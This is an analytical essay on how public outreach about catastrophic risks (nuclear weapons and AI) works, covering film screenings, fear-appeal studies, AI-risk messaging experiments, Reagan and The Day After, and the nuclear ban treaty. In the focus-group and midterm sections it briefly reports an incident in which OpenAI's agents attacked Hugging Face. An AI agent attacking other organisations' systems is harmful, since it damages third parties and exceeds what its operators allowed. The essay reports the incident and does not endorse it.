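A discussion after a screening gives the host some influence over what people take away from somebody else's film. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science on Screen* describes how the Bulletin and the Gene Siskel Film Center in Chicago showed four well-known films in February 2024, each followed by a panel. After *Contagion*, about a pandemic, a member of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board discussed biological threats. The board's chair, Daniel Holz, spoke after *Don't Look Up*, a satire in which two astronomers find a comet heading for Earth and nobody will listen to them. The other films were *Godzilla* and *WarGames*, in which a teenage hacker nearly starts a nuclear war by playing what he thinks is a game.

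These films were good choices for reaching new people. Someone with no interest in arms control might go to see *Godzilla* on its seventieth anniversary and stay for the discussion. The experts can also explain which parts of the story could happen. However, the Bulletin gives no attendance figures, and a cinema holds only a few hundred people. At its lighter online event on 29 July 2026, a panel debated the ten best films about global risks and whether each was entertaining, a useful case study or both. This gives film fans an easy way into the subject, provided that the invitation reaches people outside the Bulletin's own circle.

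A panel can also work against the film. After Dartmouth College showed *The AI Doc* on 28 May, the panellists agreed that it amplified the hype and anxiety that help AI companies attract investment, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026). They turned the conversation to inequality, regulation and loneliness. When a student asked what graduates could do in a job market shaped by AI, the main advice was to build strong relationships with other people. This is sensible, but it has little to do with the film's appeal to viewers to call Congress. If people left less worried about extinction, that might have been because of the panel, whereas any increase in worry might have come from the film.

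Hosts could separate the film's effect from the discussion's quite cheaply. They could randomly divide the audience into three groups and give each a short questionnaire at a different time: before the film, between the film and the discussion, or after the discussion. The difference between the first two groups' average answers would estimate the film's immediate effect, and the difference between the last two would estimate the discussion's. Each person would answer only once, which should reduce demand effects (people giving the answers they think the host wants). The host would have to count the people who left before the discussion, since they may be the ones who liked the film least. Detecting a small effect would require about 400 people per group, or six full houses in a 200-seat cinema, which is within reach for a campaign that already asks its supporters to hold screenings.

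## Fear, hope and everyday harms in the message

Tristan Harris hopes that *The AI Doc* will make people afraid enough to demand change, while Lawrence Krauss worried that the Doomsday Clock might make people too frightened to do anything. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether fear gets people to act, mostly using health messages. Experiments on AI messages are much more recent. Campaigners disagree about whether to talk to the public about human extinction at all.

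### When a threat moves people to act

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat. According to the extended parallel process model, the main theory of how fear appeals work, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems minor. If the threat alarms them, they consider whether the recommended remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

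People who are confident of both try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. People who lack that confidence try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, play down the threat or reject the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. A peace campaigner who describes burning cities without suggesting any action may therefore lead an audience to avoid thinking about them.

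Results from small experiments on this theory vary widely. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) includes two examples in its pooled analysis. In one, researchers urged people with bulimia to seek help. A frightening message greatly increased help-seeking when it came with an assurance that getting help would be easy (d = 1.40) and reduced it when it came with a warning that getting help would be hard (d = −0.60), as the theory predicts. In the other, on exercise, the frightening message worked best with no reassurance (d = 1.42). Each of these figures comes from only 22 to 40 people.

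The best general estimate available, from all 248 samples and 27,372 people, is that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35. A typical person who received the more frightening message was more in line with its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

High levels of fear were not clearly more effective than moderate levels. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, the average difference was −0.05, with a margin of error wide enough to include a modest gain or loss. Fear appeals worked better at encouraging one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than lasting habits.

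Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined how information about the remedy changes a message's effect. They pooled 158 comparisons, many from the same studies, and found a similar average effect of 0.31. The effect was 0.35 when a message included a claim that the remedy works and 0.18 when it gave no information about that. Assuring people that they could carry out the remedy made no measurable difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without). Under the theory, both kinds of assurance should matter, but only the exercise experiment had varied them separately, so nobody can yet rule out that self-efficacy matters.

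The encyclopedia entry *Appeals* (2022) takes the stricter view that fear appeals work only when people believe in the remedy. An older review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that strong fear combined with a weak remedy produced the most defensive reactions. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, even when the message did not mention a remedy.

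People's existing beliefs may partly explain this. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet knows that quitting helps, whether or not the leaflet mentions it. A visitor to an exhibition on nuclear weapons may know of no remedy, or may doubt that one person can have any influence. Leaving out the remedy therefore probably matters more at the exhibition than in the leaflet.

The averages may also be too high for messages about large-scale risks. About 80% of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled concerned health. In the 11 on environmental or social topics, the average effect was 0.06, about the same as that of Pollution Pods. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear differences between topics, so the low figure is uncertain, but it is a reason not to expect 0.29 from a talk on nuclear weapons. Few researchers check what people do afterwards. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals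 in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles on frightening vaccination messages. Only one measured behaviour, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

### What frightening texts about AI do

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, ran one of the first tests of messages about AI's dangers in 2023. In ten surveys of 50 people each, American and Dutch adults read a news article or watched a video on the subject. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after. The average rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. Kestin and Soares measured a similar rise at Harvard, where the audience was far more worried to begin with.

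The surveys had no comparison group, and people answered the same question twice in one sitting, so demand effects could explain some of the rise. The surveys also measured the share of people who became more aware of the risk, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. This share averaged 40%, but it does not subtract people who moved AI down the list, so it would be above zero even if the articles had no effect.

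A student's experiment with 1,200 Americans had a stronger design because it included a control group and assigned people at random. Participants outside the control group each read one of three articles on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The fear article dealt only with the dangers, the hope article stressed promising work on preventing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

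| What people were asked | What the articles did |
|---|---|
| How great is the risk from AI? | The fear article raised the rating most, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three raised support; the hope article had the highest average, but the differences between articles could be chance |
| Should some AI development pause for six months? | The fear article raised support most |
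| Do you intend to read or talk more about AI risks? | The fear and hope articles both raised intentions slightly |

In the control group, 2% of people rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more. The hope article seems to have done well because readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective, which fits the evidence on response efficacy.

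This explanation is tentative. The student did not vary belief in regulation separately from the rest of the article, so people who already liked regulation may have rated it as more effective. The study used only one article for each emotional tone, so another difference between the texts could be responsible. The student also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

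In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. They surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after a reading session. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such wording, and the wording made little difference. The other 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe dangers from AI, including one article that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

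The Doomsday readers came away with a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, although this question was closest to the packet's subject.

The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for groups that want governments to require safety tests, because it suggests that a frightening text can weaken belief in the remedy they propose. But the evidence for this loss is weak. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the same set first, so the second set may simply have drawn more pessimistic answers. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, which makes that result more reliable.

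Stories about one person may raise more concern than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave figures for the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but the versions about a victim raised more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

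The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was set in the future, while the others came from news reports, so a danger can seem vivid even if it has never happened. One reader of the study objected that greater concern is a poor goal unless people also learn something true. The objection is fair because a moving story can make an unlikely event seem likely.

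### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is the wrong subject for a mass audience. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

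Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the messages but doesn't measure how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 11. The jobs message could win most of the comparisons even though the two are almost equally useful. The most compelling theme also may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

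Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is a weak theme, although they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. One is that reminders of death make people defensive. According to terror management theory, people who think about dying cling harder to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss the message.

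Research on fear appeals gives this argument little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, 89 of which involved messages that mentioned death, and none of the three predictions they drew from terror management theory was confirmed. The Seismic ranking doesn't fit the argument well either, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about death, came third, ahead of inequality and mental health.

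Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and even highly educated people who know about this bias tend to guess too low. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up their own development, can therefore seem unrealistic. This explanation is plausible, but the bias matters only when the audience has to project a trend, so a speaker can avoid it by describing what AI systems have already done.

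Their best argument is that people engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Any parent can imagine losing a child, and searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

Nuclear war looks like a counterexample, because *The Day After* drew a huge audience in 1983 even though nobody had lived through a full nuclear war either. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people at the time knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation fits Europe and Japan better than the United States, where the film was shown. No bomber had destroyed a city on the American mainland, and most Americans alive in 1983 were born after the war. Fiske found that Americans described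 nuclear war mainly in abstract terms.

The film made the war easier to relate to by setting it in Kansas, among farmers and doctors. This supports the idea that personal relevance matters, but also suggests that storytellers can create relevance for a danger their audience has never experienced. The nuclear freeze campaign also had the advantage of a remedy that anyone could explain in a sentence. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the film as a clear success in changing opinion and policy, but the surveys don't support so strong a claim.

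Other results on AI suggest that the public does worry about the larger dangers. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, and 57% are concerned about its effect on jobs. Teneo's *Persuasion with precision*, a British study by a communications consultancy, found that safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control now worry politicians and the public more than jobs do. But that group of concerns includes fraud, an everyday harm, so the finding doesn't show that people care more about extinction than about work. People may also worry about a danger without finding a message about it persuasive.

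A campaign can use both kinds of message. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they hear it. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name the client who commissioned the research, but the purpose was to find a persuasive case for safety rules.

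The script that worked for all four groups began with present problems such as job losses, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to a recent incident, followed by future catastrophes, and ended with specific rules such as government testing and a required "kill switch". In July, the argument about catastrophe had relied on warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

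Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the effect of the incident alone is uncertain. But the result is believable and matches the advice to use concrete examples. It also suggests that a real event can make catastrophe a usable subject, a possibility that a 2025 test of short messages could easily have missed.

In the July round, participants supported the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. An organisation that mainly wants those rules may therefore not need to convince everyone that AI could end humanity. Conservatives preferred specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently. A speaker could address these doubts about response efficacy directly.

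Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI and judged many of its arguments weak. This is little reassurance for campaigners, because Teneo found one argument in favour of AI that raised support from 45% to 56%.

Whether to lead with everyday harms also depends on what laws the resulting concern would produce. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which could later help prevent catastrophes too. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls or age limits. Those measures would do very little about a system its developers could no longer control. An organisation that mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs could also lose people's trust when they learn its main concern.

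### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics think the public already hears too much about extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive". The editors wanted people to discuss AI's current risks. Some critics add that talk of distant catastrophe benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from harms such as biased decisions and fake pornography.

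Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about AI's existential risks distract individual readers from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned each person to see either no headlines or five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

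Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms, and may have raised them slightly. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A small distracting effect is possible, but the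 experiments don't consistently show one.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly found that people who feared uncontrollable AI were also more concerned about misinformation. That is only a correlation, and people who are generally anxious about technology would probably worry about both.

These studies answer the objection as it applies to readers' beliefs. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, because the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. Space on a newspaper's front page, time in parliament and research money are limited, so extinction could still crowd out other harms there. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes claimed only that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

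### Designing an exhibition or a talk

Most of these experiments tested people reading on a screen, so applying the results to a gallery or lecture hall requires inference. The best-supported advice is to offer a remedy and explain why it would work. An exhibition on AI could end with a particular bill, an example of public pressure that helped pass an earlier law, and a desk where visitors can write to their representative. Asking for one letter also suits fear appeals, which have been found to work better for a single act than for a lasting habit. The explanation should be honest that a letter cannot protect its writer as a tetanus vaccine can, and that it matters mainly as one of many.

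Curators probably gain little by making a frightening room more frightening, so they could use the space and money to show the remedy instead. The hopeful works at ArtCOP21 took a similar approach, showing visitors solutions as well as problems.

For a general audience, a speaker could begin with a familiar harm, then describe a real incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, and then turn to extinction. A story about one person affected may help more than another statistic, as long as the speaker makes clear whether it is true. People who came to hear about extinction may find the slow start evasive, so the speaker could reach the subject sooner with them.

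The right balance of fear and hope also depends on the goal. The student's experiment suggests that fear is more useful for winning support for a pause, while a convincing account of how regulation would work may matter at least as much for winning support for it. Organisers could test the second idea by keeping the letter desk open every day but choosing days at random to display the explanation of why letters work, then comparing how many letters visitors write on days with and without it.

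## From public concern to political action

A letter that an exhibition visitor writes to a legislator reduces risk only if it helps change what a government does. Outreach could change government action through voters, decision-makers in the audience, or organisations that become strong enough to lobby.

| Route | How outreach would change policy | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Many citizens care more, and politicians respond to win or keep their votes | The outreach raised concern, and politicians changed position because of that concern |
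| Direct | An event moves a few people who make the decisions themselves | Records of what a decision-maker thought before and after, and of a decision that followed from the change |
| Organised | An organisation gains members, money or allies and uses them to lobby | The outreach caused the growth, and the lobbying changed a decision |

One event can influence voters, leaders and campaign groups at once. *The Day After* reached tens of millions of voters, President Reagan watched it, and nuclear freeze groups used it to recruit. Researchers can't test what a president would have decided without seeing a film, so most of the evidence about effects on policy is historical.

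### Reagan and The Day After

Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before ABC broadcast it. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Craig (2023) argues in *‘The Day After’* that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

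The most frequently quoted evidence is from Reagan's diary. Reagan (1983), in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But he also wrote that he couldn't say whether it would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was a view he already held before watching it, that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

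In another *Diary Entry*, dated 18 November, Reagan (1983) called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to appear on ABC straight after it, and the administration planned to argue that the film showed why "we must keep on doing what we're doing". Reagan also worried that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them, and he recorded a talk with Shultz about opening new channels to Moscow. He described a military briefing on the American plan for nuclear war as "most sobering". Reagan mentioned the film only as a publicity problem, although the same entry shows new thinking about the Soviet Union.

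Craig also quotes Reagan as saying that the sequence of events in the briefing paralleled the film. This is the best argument for the film's influence, because it suggests that Reagan understood the war plan partly through the film. But the comparison isn't in Reagan's diary entry for that day, so he may have made it only later. The popular story that Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film isn't good evidence, since Meyer has called it a myth.

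The order of events matters here. Most of the dates below come from *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* by Wittner, who credits the treaty mainly to public protest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option", the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe |
| April 1982 | Reagan says publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
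| September 1983 | Soviet forces shoot down a Korean airliner |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches the film |
| November 1983 | A NATO exercise, Able Archer, alarms the Soviet military; Reagan hears the war-plan briefing; ABC broadcasts the film |
| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on the two countries' "common interests" |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev offers to negotiate on the missiles separately from American missile defence |
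| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

Both the treaty's central proposal and Reagan's most famous sentence against nuclear war predate the film. The United States also went ahead with deploying new Pershing missiles in Europe after the broadcast, as Craig acknowledges. If the film changed anything, it was most likely the speech of January 1984.

Historians disagree about that speech. Beth Fischer, as summarised in the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, argues that Reagan's Soviet policy reversed within ten weeks, after the airliner, the film, the briefing and Able Archer had brought out his long-standing horror of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev can't have caused the change, because he took power more than a year later. *Reagan's Plan* argues that Reagan hadn't changed his mind. He had long meant to negotiate once America was stronger, and he began the speech by declaring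 that it now was.

Other accounts stress different causes for the change in Reagan's attitude. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, recalled the president being bothered by an intelligence report that the Soviets seriously thought he might strike first. *The Second Cold War* dates the change to before Able Archer and attributes it partly to Reagan's moderate views and partly to the coming election. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) gives weight to his sincere wish to abolish nuclear weapons, but describes him as Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner".

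Reagan's older speeches don't rule out an effect of the film, since he could have held the same wish for years and acted on it only when something prompted him. But the film was one of at least four possible prompts within about ten weeks, and no record shows a decision that depended on it. The fairest reading is that the film deepened a fear Reagan already had. By 1987, its contribution to the treaty must have been small compared with Gorbachev's concession.

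This story is also subject to selection bias. People retell it because a treaty followed, while nobody collects the cases of presidents and ministers who watched a disturbing film, felt depressed and changed nothing. One famous success is therefore little evidence of how often the direct route works. It does show that the route doesn't need a large audience, since a tape and one willing viewer were enough, but it is unclear whether the White House would have asked for the tape without the public row.

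### Do politicians follow the public?

Wittner's evidence for the public route is stronger than the evidence for the film, because it comes from the movement's opponents, who had little reason to flatter the protesters. McFarlane told him that the White House took the freeze campaign seriously as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election in 1984. From spring 1982, McFarlane chaired a group of officials from several agencies and told them each to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the re-election plan, recalled that public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability".

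Congress also put pressure on the administration by funding only 50 of the 200 MX missiles it wanted, and senators made their support even for those conditional on serious arms talks. European allies, facing huge demonstrations, pressed for a deal too.

The zero option shows how this pressure can bind politicians to a concession they made for show, if enough people remember it. Some officials later said that the administration had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse, so that it would calm European opinion and the American missiles would go in anyway. When Gorbachev proved willing to make such a deal in 1987, Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite".

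This evidence concerns years of mass protest, which is very different from a gallery visit. It also leaves open whether politicians respond to public opinion itself or only to organised groups. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by telling officials what the public thinks. Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Marek Vranka and Stephen Herzog published such an experiment in November 2025, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”*.

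Researchers asked 103 members of the British parliament, 406 British government employees and 420 American government employees to imagine advising their country's leader. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of soldiers and civilians in a chemical weapons attack. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it.

| Group | Likely to advise a nuclear strike when the public opposed it | When the public supported it |
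|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| Members of the British parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for members of parliament narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. In a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the differences were only about 9 to 11 points, and the effect was clear only among British government employees.

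Officials do seem to respond to public opinion, at least in an imagined crisis, but the size of the effect is less encouraging for organisers. The two fictional polls differed by about 62 points of public support, and that difference moved officials by 16 to 23 points. If the response were proportional, which the researchers did not test, a campaign that shifted the public by three points would shift officials by about one. The effect also runs in both directions, since officials were more willing to advise a nuclear strike when the public wanted one.

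Even a persuaded public may not ask for a different policy. In *Causal beliefs about nuclear deterrence drive nuclear attitudes but not policy preferences*, Vranka, Rosendorf and Smetana gave some of 814 American adults arguments against the idea that nuclear weapons keep the peace, including that India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999 although both had the bomb. The others read about international trade. The arguments weakened people's belief in deterrence and lowered their opinion of nuclear weapons, but did not significantly change the policies they wanted.

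With 814 people, the study could probably have detected a small effect (a d of about 0.2), but not a tiny one. The result is also plausible, because someone can accept that deterrence sometimes fails and still not want their own country to disarm before its rivals do. A speaker who wants support for a treaty would therefore have to argue for the treaty itself and explain what would happen if the other side cheated.

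Governments also argue against campaigners. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested the US government's criticisms of the ban treaty on 1,219 Americans. The criticisms raised opposition to the treaty, especially when they concerned security or the treaty's effect on existing institutions, but barely changed how people felt about nuclear weapons in general. Most experiments on outreach present only one side, so campaigners' messages face fewer counterarguments in them than in real politics. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, describes newer work by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino that sets hawkish and dovish arguments against each other.

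Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes differences between public and expert opinion partly to the public's limited knowledge of nuclear weapons and the issue's low salience. Low salience is a particular problem for efforts to influence policy through public opinion, because politicians have little to fear from an opinion that hardly anyone votes on, even if nine in ten voters hold it.

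### The campaign for a nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a UN conference adopted in 2017, is the clearest recent case of outreach through organisations. World Politics Review credits it to a "massive, years-long global civil society campaign" about what nuclear weapons do to people. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of groups in many countries, led the campaign and won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for it.

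The campaign shifted the discussion of nuclear weapons towards their humanitarian consequences. Diplomats had usually talked about deterrence and the balance between arsenals, an approach that favours nuclear-armed states. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian consequences, where doctors, relief agencies and climate scientists explained what would follow an explosion and why no country could care for the wounded. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and people from nuclear test areas described what had happened to them. About 130 governments attended the first conference and nearly 160 attended the third.

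These meetings resembled other organisations' public events in some ways. They included talks, testimony and discussion, and the best-known speakers, such as the Hiroshima survivor Setsuko Thurlow, told one person's story rather than presenting statistics. But most of the audience were diplomats whose governments could vote for a treaty, and ICAN's members stayed in contact with them between meetings. The campaign also chose a forum where the nuclear powers had no veto, so it did not need to win over the American or Russian public.

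The effect of the testimony itself is harder to judge. Many of the governments that voted for the treaty had wanted nuclear disarmament for decades, and some would have supported a ban without hearing from survivors. But the treaty's preamble mentions the survivors' suffering, and the treaty obliges members to help people harmed by nuclear weapons use or testing. Traditional arms control treaties contain nothing like that. The humanitarian campaign therefore probably shaped what the treaty covers, even if its effect on the number of votes is unclear.

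The treaty became international law in 2021 and bans its members from making, testing, owning, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By the end of its first review conference, in December 2026, 101 countries had signed or joined it, according to nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members agreed on a mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

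No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so it has not required any country to dismantle a warhead. Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that members used their declaration to express alarm at the modernisation of arsenals and a growing reliance on deterrence. ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* describes the risk of nuclear use as arguably the highest since the Second World War.

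Supporters expect the nuclear weapons ban to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful to own, as earlier treaties did for landmines. That may happen, and five years is too short to rule it out. So far the campaign has done much to change international law but very little to reduce arsenals, because the countries easiest to recruit are those without the weapons. A similar campaign for AI would most easily recruit countries without the dangerous technology, and a treaty among them would leave the leading AI companies free to carry on.

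### AI before the 2026 midterms

Public concern about AI and political attention to it both rose before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Groups that warn of catastrophe had been spreading their message through a bestselling book, lectures, contests and *The AI Doc*. These efforts may have contributed to both increases.

But nearly everything else that could worry voters increased at the same time. Companies released much stronger models, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. People feared for their jobs, and towns argued over data centres. A voter who has never heard of superintelligence still adds to the political attention on AI by complaining to a candidate about an electricity bill.

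Outreach and events strengthen each other, so the rise also cannot simply be divided into a share for each. The Hugging Face attack, for example, seems to have made warnings of catastrophe more plausible to Engagious' focus groups. Suppose the share of voters who name AI as a top issue rises from 6% to 12%, but would have reached only 9% without outreach and only 7% without the incidents and other news. Outreach then made a difference of three points and the news made a difference of five. Together these come to eight points, more than the total rise of six.

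Some campaigners point to mentions in legislatures as signs of influence. According to the publicity for Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), politicians had cited *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the US Congress and the House of Lords. A citation shows that the book reached a legislator or an aide, but not that it changed anyone's mind, since politicians also quote books that support what they already think.

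A campaign could get better evidence by randomizing the order in which it visits places. It might list forty congressional districts, choose twenty at random for its first screenings and talks, and visit the rest six months later. National news would reach both groups equally, so if representatives in the first twenty received more letters about AI during those six months, or raised the subject more often, the outreach would be the likely reason. A trial with forty districts could detect only a large effect, but it would still provide more evidence than anyone has now.

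### What a lecture and a film might produce

A rough calculation can show which missing number matters most. For the public route, the number of extra acts, such as letters to legislators, is:

acts = reach × change × persistence × share who act

"Change" is the share of the audience whose concern rises, and "persistence" is the share of those people who are still more concerned months later. Kestin and Soares supply the first two figures for a lecture. About 180 people attended at Harvard, and 89 of them answered twice. Among those 89, the number who raised their estimate of the risk exceeded the number who lowered it by 23. That difference is 13% of the audience if nobody else's estimate changed, and 26% if the others' estimates changed in the same way.

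No study gives the remaining figures for a talk on AI, so the ranges below are guesses. The film has 80 million viewers, roughly the audience of *The Day After*. The range for its effect on viewers is wide because the surveys in 1983 gave conflicting results.

| | Lecture | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 180 | 80 million |
| Change | 13–26% | 0.5–5% |
| Persistence | 10–50% | 10–50% |
| Share who act | 1–20% | 1–20% |
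| Extra acts | 0.02–5 | 400–400,000 |

At the low end, an organiser would need to hold about forty such lectures to get one letter, while at the high end one lecture would produce almost five. The share of people who act contributes most to that range, with a factor of twenty, compared with five for persistence and two for change. It is also the largest unknown for the film, ahead of change, which contributes a factor of ten. Other guesses would give other results, but the Harvard survey at least limits how far the figure for change can vary, and there is no comparable evidence for the share who act.

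The top of the range for *The Day After* is almost certainly too high. Researchers who checked contacts with Congress and the White House in 1983 found no surge. An extra 400,000 letters would have been hard to miss, though 400 would have gone unnoticed.

Costs don't settle whether *The Day After* or a lecture is better value. Reagan put the film's cost at $7 million, or roughly $23 million at today's prices, which is about 29 cents per viewer, excluding airtime and advertising. A lecture costing $2,000, a modest figure invented for comparison, works out at $11 per person. Yet the cost per political act ranges from about $58 to $58,000 for the film and from about $425 to $87,000 for the lecture. These ranges overlap so much that the film's much lower cost per viewer proves little. ABC also paid for the film, and few campaigns can count on a television network to do that.

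Where the letters go also matters. Four hundred letters spread across the 435 House districts average less than one per district, too few for any office to notice. Five letters written after a lecture would mostly come from one town and reach one or two offices in the same week. A film campaign could concentrate its letters somewhat by holding screenings in the districts of a few undecided legislators and inviting their staff.
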